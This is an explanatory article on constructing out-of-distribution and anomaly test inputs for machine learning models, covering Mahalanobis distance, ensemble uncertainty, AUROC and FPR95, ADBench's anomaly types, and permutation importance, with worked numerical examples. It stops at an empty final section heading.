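# Building out-of-distribution test inputs: random replacement, recombination of familiar features, and what each tests

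## Familiar values, unfamiliar combinations, and how uncertainty is measured

Builders usually test a machine learning model on examples from the same source as its training data, the examples it learned from. In use, the model also receives inputs from elsewhere. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. A classifier returns an answer for both kinds. If its answer to an OOD input is unreliable, the output should ideally include a number that indicates this, so that a doctor or a program can disregard the answer. Testers check whether it does by building OOD inputs and measuring how the model's uncertainty changes.

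Testers mostly build out-of-distribution inputs in one of two ways. In *random replacement*, the tester changes one or more features (the values that make up an input, such as the columns of a table) to values chosen without regard to the other features or to what is possible. In *recombination*, the tester assembles an input from values or parts that each occur in the training data but never together. A recombination is *realistic* if it could occur in the world. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), a study of models for intensive care patients, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. A hospital model's training data from before the outbreak might include no patient with the new combinations of symptoms, although hospitals had recorded fever, cough and low blood oxygen for decades.

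### Marginal and joint distributions

A distribution describes how often each possible input occurs. The *marginal distribution* of a feature describes how its values vary on their own, and the *joint distribution* describes how all the features vary together. In a table of patients of all ages, an age of four and a weight of 80 kilograms are both ordinary under their marginal distributions, but a four-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms is unusual under the joint distribution.

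Ulmer and colleagues count a data point as OOD if the distribution it comes from, q(x), differs from the training distribution p(x). This definition compares sources of data, so it is less useful for classifying single inputs. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers a model that estimates an aircraft's position from photographs of a runway. If an eagle appears in the corner of one photograph and no training photograph contained an eagle, then strictly the training distribution could never have produced that photograph, yet one would expect the model to estimate the position well. Nearly every large image is new in some such way. Valentin therefore proposes to call an input in-distribution when a true answer exists for it, the model's uncertainty is very likely to be accurate there, and retrained versions of the model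 give similar predictions. This may well be the better definition for certifying an aircraft system, but it is awkward for testing uncertainty estimates because it makes their accuracy a condition of being in-distribution, and so assumes what the test is meant to check.

Whether an OOD input has a correct answer also affects what a tester can measure. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distinguish shifted versions of ordinary test inputs, such as rotated handwritten digits, from inputs taken from a completely different dataset. A rotated 4 is still a 4, so a tester can check whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. A digit classifier cannot label a letter correctly, so the tester can only examine its uncertainty. When Ovadia and colleagues tested images from a different dataset, most of the methods they compared gave high-confidence predictions.

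### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

An example with two features makes the difference between familiar values and familiar combinations precise. Each feature is standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a correlation of 0.9, so when one is high, the other nearly always is too. The three inputs to compare are (2, 2), (2, −2) and (10, 0).

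Feature by feature, the first two are equally ordinary. Each value lies two standard deviations from its mean, inside the limit of 2.5 that Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give as an example of the classical rule for flagging single values. To see how they differ, one needs a distance that takes the correlation into account. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

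$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where μ is the centre of the data and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two standardised features with correlation ρ the formula reduces to

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With ρ = 0.9 the denominator is 0.19. The point (2, 2) gives (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2, so its distance is about 2.1. For (2, −2) the middle term changes sign: (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, a distance of about 8.9. For (10, 0) the result is 100/0.19 = 526, a distance of about 22.9. (Anyone who checks these numbers with the standard functions in R or Matlab will get 4.2, 80 and 526, since those functions return the squared distance, as *Statistical analysis of periodic data in neuroscience* (2021) warns.)

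The gap arises because the data form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal where the two features are equal. The standard deviation is about 1.38 along the cloud but only about 0.32 across it. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the centre, 2.83, but the first lies in the direction of the cloud's length and the second in the direction of its width.

The point (2, 2) is typical. About 12% of in-distribution points lie farther out, and it is well inside the ellipse that holds 97.5% of the data, whose edge is at a distance of 2.7. The point (2, −2) is a recombination, because many training rows have a first value near 2 and many have a second value near −2, but almost none have both. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, build inputs of this type by swapping blocks of features between real observations,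 and describe them as anomalies that "preserve feature marginals while breaking feature dependence". The point (10, 0) is a random replacement, made by taking a row at the centre and changing its first value to 10.

That last point is odd in two ways. A value of 10 is far outside anything in the data, and a first value of 10 would normally come with a second value of about 9. If the tester had also changed the second value to 9, the distance would have been exactly 10, only slightly more than that of (2, −2). Distance alone therefore can't distinguish extreme values in a familiar relation, as in (10, 9), from familiar values in an unfamiliar relation, as in (2, −2).

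The distance is also only as good as the estimate of Σ used to compute it. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body and brain weights of 28 animal species on a logarithmic scale. Three dinosaurs stand out for their heavy bodies and light brains, but their distances are unremarkable when Σ is computed from all 28 species, because including the dinosaurs stretches the ellipse. They show up as outliers when Σ is estimated robustly, by fitting it to the majority of the species. A tester measuring how far a constructed input lies from the training data should therefore keep constructed inputs out of the estimate.

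### Uncertainty scores

A classifier normally outputs a probability for each class, not a Mahalanobis distance. An *uncertainty score* is computed from the model's output and should be higher when the prediction is less certain. The oldest baseline uses the *maximum class probability*, also called the maximum softmax probability after softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) writes it as the largest p(y = c | x) over all classes c. Because this measures confidence, subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score.

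*Entropy* uses all the probabilities: H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. The sets 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 have the same maximum probability, but the first has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the second 1.37, because the second divides the remaining 0.4 between two classes.

Neither score distinguishes between two reasons a prediction can be spread out. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a fair coin, which stays unpredictable even after a million tosses. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) traces it to training data that are limited, biased or incomplete. OOD inputs are supposed to raise epistemic uncertainty, so testers want to measure it separately.

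The common way is an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. *JUCAL* (2026) contrasts two situations. In one, every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes. In the other, every member strongly favours a class, but the members favour different ones. Put numbers on it with two members and two classes. If both members output 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 0.5 and 0.5. If one outputs 0.95 and 0.05 and the other 0.05 and 0.95, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5. The maximum class probability and the entropy of the average are identical in the two cases. The difference appears when one splits the entropy, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) does:

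entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information.

When both members are undecided, their average entropy is the full one bit and the mutual information is zero. When they contradict each other, each has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.71 bits. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement. The members' average entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues also use a simpler measure of disagreement, the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

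It is disputed how far that reading can be trusted. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) equates epistemic uncertainty with reducible loss, the part of a model's average prediction error that would vanish if its probabilities were exactly right. This holds on average over one distribution of inputs, for calibrated models, whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Calibration cannot be assumed outside that distribution. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibrating a model on ordinary held-out data did not keep it calibrated on shifted data.

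*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty does not always match the usual definition. Young constructs a case in which the measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, although no quantity of training data reduces it. Collecting more of the same data may never reach the missing region. The correlated features show more simply how this could happen. A new training row has about a 4 in 10¹⁸ chance of landing as far out as (2, −2), so a larger sample from the same source will not fill that corner, though a few rows from a different source might. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement depends on the training procedure and can fall to zero while the true epistemic term stays positive. Low disagreement on an OOD input is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what it needs there, because the ensemble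 members may share a mistake.

Some scores don't use the class probabilities. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes one that applies the Mahalanobis distance to the network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the network computes from an input on the way to its answer. The method finds a centre for each class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes, then bases the score on the distance to the nearest centre. This uses the geometry of the example above, but in features that the network has learned. If training has discarded the difference between (2, 2) and (2, −2), measuring distances in the embeddings cannot recover it.

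### AUROC and FPR95

A *detector* is a rule that labels an input OOD when its score passes a threshold. The most common measure of a score's quality, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. *SG-OIF* (2025) gives the same pairwise formula for telling noisy from clean samples.

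Suppose three in-distribution inputs have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The OOD input at 0.3 scores higher than two of the in-distribution inputs, and those at 0.5 and 0.6 score higher than all three. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 89%. A tie would count as half a pair. Random ranking gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

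Results below 50% also occur, meaning that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more ordinary than real ones. Pasarkar and Dieng moved embeddings of real photographs slightly in an unused direction, and on one set of them a nearest-neighbour detector, which looks for inputs without close neighbours, reached an AUROC of only 18.8%. A plausible reason is that each altered input lay very close to the real one it came from. So the way a test input is built can make one detector fail but not another.

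AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked and doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) cautions that it can look too optimistic when they are very rare. For example, a detector might flag 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of in-distribution ones. Given 10 OOD inputs and 10,000 in-distribution ones, it would raise about 500 false alarms and fewer than 10 correct ones.

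FPR95 is the error rate on one class of inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of the other, and papers differ on which class is which. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted as in-distribution, and measures the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. *What Information Matters?* and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) set it so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and measure the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

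The choice of which class counts as positive can change FPR95 a great deal, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which convention was used. Suppose there are 20 in-distribution and 20 OOD inputs. Sixteen of the OOD inputs score above every in-distribution input, and the other four score below 15 of the in-distribution inputs and above the remaining five. If the threshold is set to accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, it sits near the top of their range and also accepts the four low-scoring OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 20%. If it is set to catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs, it must drop until it also flags 15 in-distribution inputs, so FPR95 is 75%. The scores are the same in both calculations, and so is the AUROC, at 85%.

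Many benchmarks report these measures separately for *near-OOD* inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and *far-OOD* inputs, which are very unlike it. The boundary between the two varies by benchmark. In the image benchmark OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD data differ in meaning, for instance by showing other kinds of object, while far-OOD data also differ more strongly in appearance. Far-OOD inputs can be harder to detect than near-OOD inputs, despite being less like the training data. *AOE* (2026) reports results for the maximum softmax probability on models trained with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the AUROC is 90.7% for far-OOD and 88.0% for near-OOD. On models trained with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it is 77.8% for far-OOD and 80.3% for near-OOD.

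### Three questions about a test input

A tester can ask three separate questions about a test input: whether each value is familiar on its own, whether the combination is absent from training, and whether the input could occur in the world. The contrast between random replacement and recombination merges these questions, because it suggests that an input is either plainly wrong or new but plausible.

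In the second question, "absent" has to mean that the training data contain nothing sufficiently close, because with continuous measurements almost every new input is an exact combination of values that never occurred before. Valentin applies this definition by picking two features of a random example, removing from the training set every example that matches it in both features to within a chosen tolerance, training on the rest, and testing on the removed examples. This ensures that the combination is absent from the training set, whereas a tester who only shuffles values has to check for that afterwards.

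The answers vary across five kinds of test input. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) generate uniform noise in *ADBench*, a benchmark for anomaly detection, by drawing each feature at random between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum. Ulmer and colleagues scale a single feature, multiplying it by a factor between 10 and 10,000. A tester can also shuffle a column, permuting one feature's values among the rows of a table. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) examines the errors that result when shuffling forces a model to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rearrange objects by having an image generator draw familiar things with a part mounted in an impossible position. Ulmer and colleagues also test held-out groups by excluding one type of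 patient, such as those with epilepsy, from training and including them in testing.

| Test input | Is each value or part familiar? | Is the combination absent from training? | Could it occur in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Mostly | Almost always, if features are dependent | Usually not; nothing ensures it |
| One feature scaled up | Usually not for the scaled feature | Yes, if the new value is extreme | As a recording error, yes; as a true measurement, rarely |
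| One column shuffled | Yes | Sometimes; it depends on the correlations | Sometimes; nothing ensures it |
| Object with a part moved | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Rarely, though someone could build a few of them |
| Held-out patient group | Largely, but it varies by group | Not necessarily for each patient | Yes; the patients are real |

When uniform noise replaces a feature centred on zero, about ten draws in eleven still fall inside the observed range, so the resulting inputs are unusual mostly in how their values combine. Shuffling a column preserves every value but does not guarantee an unusual row. In the correlated example, shuffling the second feature puts about 41% of the new rows outside the 97.5% ellipse, compared with 2.5% of the real ones. Most of the new rows are still typical of the real data, so a tester who labels them all OOD will blame the detector for failing to flag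 inputs that are not unusual.

Unlike the other four, held-out patients did not have to be invented. Whether they are unfamiliar has to be measured, and Ulmer and colleagues did this by counting how many features differed significantly between each group and the rest of the training set. Because that count compares features one at a time, it can miss a group whose measurements are individually ordinary but jointly unusual, although the same paper observes that real changes in a patient population tend to appear as "a new configuration of covariates".

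The tester then has to interpret the uncertainty score for each kind of input. A high score on (10, 0) is equally consistent with a model that has captured how the two features depend on each other and one that reacts to any large number. A simple check of each column's range would also have caught this input. Low scores are ambiguous too. A classifier's confidence can rise with distance from its training data, so a low score on (10, 0) doesn't necessarily mean that the input resembled the training data. A low score on (2, −2) might even be correct, since it is an open question whether a new combination should always raise uncertainty. If the true label depends only on the first feature, the second value doesn't affect it, but if the label depends on the gap between the two features, the model has almost no data to extrapolate from.

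## Uniform noise and broken dependence in an anomaly detection benchmark

ADBench, the source of the uniform noise in the table above, applies random replacement and recombination to the same datasets, so readers can compare how hard the two are to detect. It tests anomaly detection, the task of finding rows of a table that deviate from most of the others. Han and colleagues ran 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and network security. Fourteen of the algorithms are unsupervised, so they learn without labels, while the other sixteen learn from rows labeled as anomalies.

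These anomaly detectors score how unusual each row of a table is without predicting a target such as a diagnosis or price, so they don't measure a predictive model's uncertainty. OOD detection, as Pasarkar and Dieng explain, usually concerns the training distribution of one particular predictive model and relies on signals from that model, such as its confidence. The training data also differ. Han and colleagues train on 70% of the rows and test on the other 30%, with the same proportion of anomalies in both, so the detectors' training data include unlabeled anomalies. The results show which methods can find each kind of anomaly in a table, but not whether a classifier's entropy would rise on the same rows.

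### How ADBench makes its anomalies

The labelled anomalies in public datasets are a mixture of unknown types. Han and colleagues therefore discard them, fit a statistical model to the normal rows, and use it to generate new normal rows and anomalies of a chosen type. They extend a procedure from *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020). ADBench has four types of anomaly. *Global* anomalies are a form of random replacement, and *dependency* anomalies are a form of recombination. *Local* anomalies scatter too widely around a cluster of normal rows, and *clustered* anomalies form a group of their own.

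Global anomalies are the uniform noise already described, drawn between 1.1 times each feature's minimum and 1.1 times its maximum. This widens the range at both ends only if the feature takes both negative and positive values. For weights between 50 and 100 kilograms, the noise runs from 55 to 110, so it leaves out weights between 50 and 55.

These anomalies are easy to find mainly because the draws fill a box while real data occupy a small part of it. In a thousand rows, the two features with a correlation of 0.9 would typically each range from −3.2 to 3.2. The ellipse that holds 97.5% of the data covers about a fifth of that box, so about a fifth of the "anomalies" look like ordinary rows. With ten features made up of five such pairs, unrelated to each other, all five pairs look ordinary in about 1 draw in 3,000, compared with 88% of real rows.

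Dependency anomalies take more work, because the aim is to keep each feature's distribution and remove only the relations between features.

1. Estimate how each feature is distributed by *kernel density estimation*. This places a small smooth bump on every observed value and adds the bumps up, which turns a list of values into a smooth curve to draw from.
2. Estimate how the features depend on each other with a *copula*. A copula describes the joint distribution after every value has become a percentile of its own feature, so it contains the dependence and nothing about the original scales.
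3. Generate normal rows from the curves and the fitted copula together.
4. Generate anomalies from the same curves, with the copula set to complete independence.

In symbols, the joint density splits into two parts:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d) = f_1(x_1)\cdots f_d(x_d)\; c\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big).$$

Here f₁ to f_d are the curves from step 1, F turns a value into its percentile, and c is the copula's density. Where c is above 1, a combination of values is more common than it would be if the features were independent. In the correlated example, c is about 15 at (2, 2) and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ at (2, −2). Step 4 replaces c with 1 everywhere, which makes the two points equally likely.

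A copula over many features is hard to estimate all at once. Han and colleagues use a *vine copula*, which builds it from two-feature copulas, one for each pair of features. Ten features require 45 of these, and the 768 features in ADBench's text datasets require 294,528. Largely for that reason, they left their ten image and text datasets out of the experiments on anomaly types and used the other 47.

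The recipe has two weaknesses. First, generating the features independently produces many ordinary rows by chance, just as shuffling a column does. If the features in a table are barely related to begin with, nearly all the "anomalies" will be normal, and no detector could find them. Second, a smooth curve fitted to a column of category codes such as 1, 2 and 3 will produce meaningless values like 1.4. Steinbuss and Böhm therefore removed every column with fewer than ten distinct values, and dropped the Lymphography dataset because all its columns had fewer than ten. Han and colleagues kept Lymphography and use it to illustrate their four anomaly types.

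### Results by type

*KNN*, which scores a row by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, was the best unsupervised detector for both global and dependency anomalies. The *local outlier factor* (LOF), which compares the density of the data around a row with the density around its neighbours, came second on dependency anomalies. LOF was best on local anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones, and no method did well on all four types. On the original datasets, which contain a mix of anomalies, no unsupervised method was statistically better than the rest.

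On global, local and dependency anomalies, most methods that learned from labelled examples did worse than the best unsupervised method for that type. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled anomalies cannot represent all the forms a type takes. This seems especially likely for dependency anomalies, since a relation between features can break anywhere in the features' range.

Han and colleagues published the results by type as average ranks, and their appendix tables of AUROC values cover only the original datasets. For AUROC by type one can turn to Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, who repeated the experiment on 46 tables to test their own detector, MSDE. It repeatedly moves each row towards the denser data nearby and scores the row by how far it travels. The results for MSDE on the two types were:

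| Measure | Global anomalies | Dependency anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.8% | 83.4% |
| Standard deviation of AUROC | 0.5 points | 14.0 points |
| Share of true anomalies among the n highest scores | 93.5% | 38.9% |

In the last row, n is the number of anomalies in the dataset. KNN scored slightly higher than MSDE on global anomalies, and detectors including KNN, LOF and a relative of LOF beat MSDE on dependency anomalies. MSDE did much worse on dependency anomalies than on global ones, and the gap is larger than AUROC suggests. More than nine in ten of its highest-scoring rows were global anomalies in one experiment, but fewer than four in ten were dependency anomalies in the other.

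Kar and colleagues report that nearly all the detectors did well on global anomalies, which makes this type a poor way to tell good detectors from mediocre ones. In their survey of generation methods, *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) give a related reason for avoiding far-off points when training a classifier to recognise outliers. Such points are trivial to classify and can even pull the decision boundary away from the normal data, whereas points just outside the normal data help put the boundary in the right place.

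The survey also describes many options between the two recipes. The most common is to draw uniformly from a box, with a margin of 0, 10 or 20% depending on the author. A harsher method draws every feature from beyond three standard deviations, so no value is familiar. Another adds uniform noise to real rows, with a setting that ranges from 0, which leaves the row unchanged, to 1, which gives a draw from the box. A tester can therefore adjust the difficulty of random replacement, and ADBench's global anomalies are at the easy end.

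### Detectors that score one feature at a time

Three of ADBench's detectors, HBOS, COPOD and ECOD, treat each feature independently, which makes them among the fastest. HBOS, for instance, builds a histogram for each feature and gives a high score to values in sparsely filled bars. ECOD measures how far each value lies in the tail of its feature's distribution. The score of a row combines the scores of its values, in the simplest case by adding them:

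$$S(x) = s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_d(x_d).$$

The average of a sum depends only on the averages of its terms, and each of those depends only on how one feature is distributed. A dependency anomaly is drawn from the same distribution for every feature as a normal row. The average score must therefore be the same for both groups, however strongly the features depend on each other in normal data. The spread can differ, because the variance of a sum also contains the covariances between the terms:

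$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_j) + 2\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{Cov}(s_j, s_k).$$

For the anomalies, the covariances are zero.

For the correlated pair, scoring each value by its square gives S = x₁² + x₂², which separates dependency anomalies from normal rows with an AUROC of 56%, close to chance. S averages 2 for both. Its standard deviation is larger for normal rows (2.7) than for anomalies (2.0) because in a normal row one extreme value usually comes with another. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the correlation, reaches an AUROC of 76% on the same rows. It can't get near 100% because so many of the anomalies are ordinary rows. A threshold of S = 9 would flag about 3% of the normal rows and 1% of the anomalies, so investigating only the highest-scoring rows would find fewer anomalies than picking rows at random.

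The published scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. Averaged over the four anomaly types, Kar and colleagues report AUROCs of 86.3 to 86.6% for HBOS, COPOD and ECOD, and 91.1% for KNN. On clustered anomalies, HBOS and COPOD scored higher than MSDE's 95.2%. If they also scored about 99% on global anomalies, which seems likely because nearly every method did well there, they averaged at most about 76% on the local and dependency types, compared with 87% for MSDE. The shortfall must lie in those two types, but the averages don't show how it divides between them.

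The original ADBench datasets offer a looser check, because nobody knows what type their anomalies are. On a dataset of spoken vowels, KNN reached an AUROC of 97.3% and LOF 93.1%, while the single-feature detectors HBOS, COPOD and ECOD reached 72.2%, 53.2% and 45.8%. This pattern would appear if the anomalous rows had ordinary values in unusual combinations. On a breast cancer dataset, the three single-feature detectors each reached about 99% and LOF only 40.6%, so looking at one feature at a time is enough for some real anomalies.

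### How many neighbours to compare with

Steinbuss and Böhm's benchmark, which came before ADBench, ran fewer detectors on 19 datasets but varied the number of neighbours, which Han and colleagues held fixed. They ran LOF and a weighted form of KNN with 5 neighbours and with 100. On dependency outliers, LOF with 5 neighbours was the best detector. LOF and KNN with 100 neighbours were close to chance, and so was isolation forest, a popular method that separates rows by random cuts along one feature at a time.

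A calculation suggests why the number of neighbours matters so much. In a thousand rows of the correlated pair, the 5 nearest neighbours of a central row lie within about 0.07 of it, and the 100 nearest within about 0.3. The standard deviation across the narrow side of the cloud is 0.32. A detector that uses 100 neighbours therefore averages over distances similar to the cloud's narrow spread, which blurs the correlation it is supposed to detect, while one that uses 5 can still detect that the cloud is thin.

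This probably also explains the apparent conflict between KNN's first place on dependency anomalies in ADBench and the near-chance result of a nearest-neighbour method in the earlier benchmark. Han and colleagues used default settings, and Pasarkar and Dieng list a default of 5 neighbours for their own nearest-neighbour method. On this reading, both benchmarks show that a detector must use a very small neighbourhood to detect broken dependence, and their results differ only on whether KNN or LOF does it better.

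Pasarkar and Dieng swap one of four blocks in a randomly rotated image or text embedding. LOF had a higher AUROC (76 to 91%) than the nearest-neighbour method (73 to 85%) on all eight of their combinations of dataset and embedding model. Their swaps break less of the dependence between values than ADBench's construction does, because values within a block stay together and only the relation between one block and the rest is lost.

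Steinbuss and Böhm also checked whether their generated data were realistic. They trained a classifier to separate real outliers from synthetic normal rows, tested it on real data, and compared it with a classifier trained on real rows. The typical loss of accuracy was close to zero when the normal rows came from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and slightly larger when they came from the vine copula.

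Steinbuss and Böhm fitted distributions to the real labelled outliers and found that the uniform distribution described them poorly. Yet the detectors ranked much the same on real data as on uniform outliers, with isolation forest and the nearest-neighbour methods doing well on both. The ranking on dependency outliers was quite different. A detector can therefore lead on the usual real benchmarks and still miss nearly all dependency outliers, perhaps because those benchmarks contain few of them.

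### Recent work with the same anomaly types

ADBench's anomaly types remain in use. *Investigating Mask-aware Prototype Learning for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the same recipes, including the factor of 1.1 and the vine copula, and reports its new detector's clearest gains on dependency and clustered anomalies. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) applies the recipes to a single dataset of hepatitis patients, which is a weak basis for the dependency type. By ADBench's count, the dataset has 19 features, so the vine copula needs 171 two-feature copulas. These must all be estimated from only 67 normal patients, so some of the dependence that the anomalies break may be noise.

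Other papers differ on how to combine the types. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects to averaging over diverse datasets. It cites ADBench, where the overall comparison found no winner and gave practitioners little guidance, while the comparison by type led to specific recommendations. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) takes the types into account when evaluating detectors for accounting records, where reviewers can examine only a limited number of entries. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) instead puts all four types into each dataset in equal parts, arguing that real anomalies are mixed. It finds the mixture harder and suggests that methods tuned to one type may struggle with it. The mixture is probably the better guide for choosing a detector for unknown anomalies, but it is less useful for testing whether a detector notices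 broken dependence, because easy global anomalies can raise the average.

Benchmarks that follow ADBench's recipe all break dependence by removing it completely. Steinbuss and Böhm list this among the limits of their own method, since an outlier could instead follow any of infinitely many dependences that differ from the normal one. For example, the symptoms of a new group of patients would still be related to each other, but differently from those of earlier patients. A detector's score on independent draws may not predict how well it would find these new patients.

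## Shuffling one column of a table, and keeping the result possible

ADBench's dependency anomalies break the relations between all the features of a table at once. A tester can also shuffle a single column, which breaks only that feature's relation to the others. Every value is still real, but a row may describe something impossible, such as a retired child. Much of the research on such rows comes from the neighbouring field of model explanation, where shuffling a column is a standard way to measure how much a model relies on that feature.

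### Permutation importance on a four-row table

Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The procedure works for any trained model:

1. Compute the model's average error on a table.
2. Shuffle one column, leaving the other columns and the true answers in place.
3. Compute the error of the same model on the shuffled table.
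4. Subtract the first error from the second, and average the result over many shuffles.

For one shuffle of feature j, the importance is

$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where the superscript π,j marks a row after the shuffle and L measures the error of a prediction. As Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) explain in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, the shuffle should mimic the absence of the feature from the model. It is cheap because nobody has to train a second model.

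Here is one possible shuffle of the status column in a table of four people:

| Age | Status | Income (thousands) | Status after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | at school | 0 | retired |
| 12 | at school | 0 | at school |
| 38 | employed | 40 | employed |
| 71 | retired | 20 | at school |

The retired seven-year-old is impossible, but the 71-year-old at school is only unusual, since some adults go back to school. In 20 of the 24 possible orders of the statuses, at least one child has a job or a pension.

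A model that predicts income from status alone (0 for people at school, 40 for the employed and 20 for the retired) makes no errors on the original rows. After the shuffle it is off by 20 for the youngest and the oldest person, so the importance of status, measured in squared error, is (400 + 0 + 0 + 400)/4 = 200. A model that uses only age (0 below 18, 40 from 18 to 65, 20 above that) also fits the original rows perfectly, and its importance for status is 0. Both figures are sensible. But if the second model is changed to predict 500 for a retired child, the importance of status rises to 500²/4 = 62,500, even though the model's predictions for everyone who could exist stay the same.

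Shuffling a column of a real table can easily produce impossible rows. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, mention people who graduated from high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Filtering out these rows afterwards only partly solves the problem because, as they point out, there is no reliable way to tell exactly where the support of a distribution (the set of inputs it can produce) ends.

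### Predictions where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that shuffling correlated features forces a model to extrapolate, so the measured importance partly reflects the model's arbitrary behaviour in regions without data. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes it produce predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

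They tested the argument on simulated data, where the right answer is known:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon.$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. All features are independent except x₁ and x₂, which a Gaussian copula (the dependence pattern of a joint normal distribution) links with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, and averaged the results over 50 simulations.

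With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same weight, and often above x₉, whose weight is 20% larger. The linear regression kept the correct order. In another run, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important feature. More training data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but under strong correlation it only reduced the average rank, which never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

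A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant but closely correlated with it. Each tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a box. Suppose the shuffle moves a row from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), a corner without data. The box containing the new point must also contain some training rows. In some trees those rows are near (0.9, 0.9) and the prediction is about right, but in others they are near (0.1, 0.1) and the prediction is far too low. The forest's average therefore changes when only x₂ has changed, which makes x₂ look important.

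Neural networks failed differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. An ensemble's disagreement measures this variation, so the rows that distort an importance score may be useful for testing uncertainty.

The linear regression did well because the true relation was linear, so the plane it fitted to data along the diagonal was also right in the corners. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* repeats the ten-feature simulation and finds inflated importance for the forest but not for the neural network. This is plausibly because the network had learned the linear relation well enough to explain about 99% of the variance on new data, and its predictions stayed linear in the corners.

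### Retraining the model or restricting the shuffle

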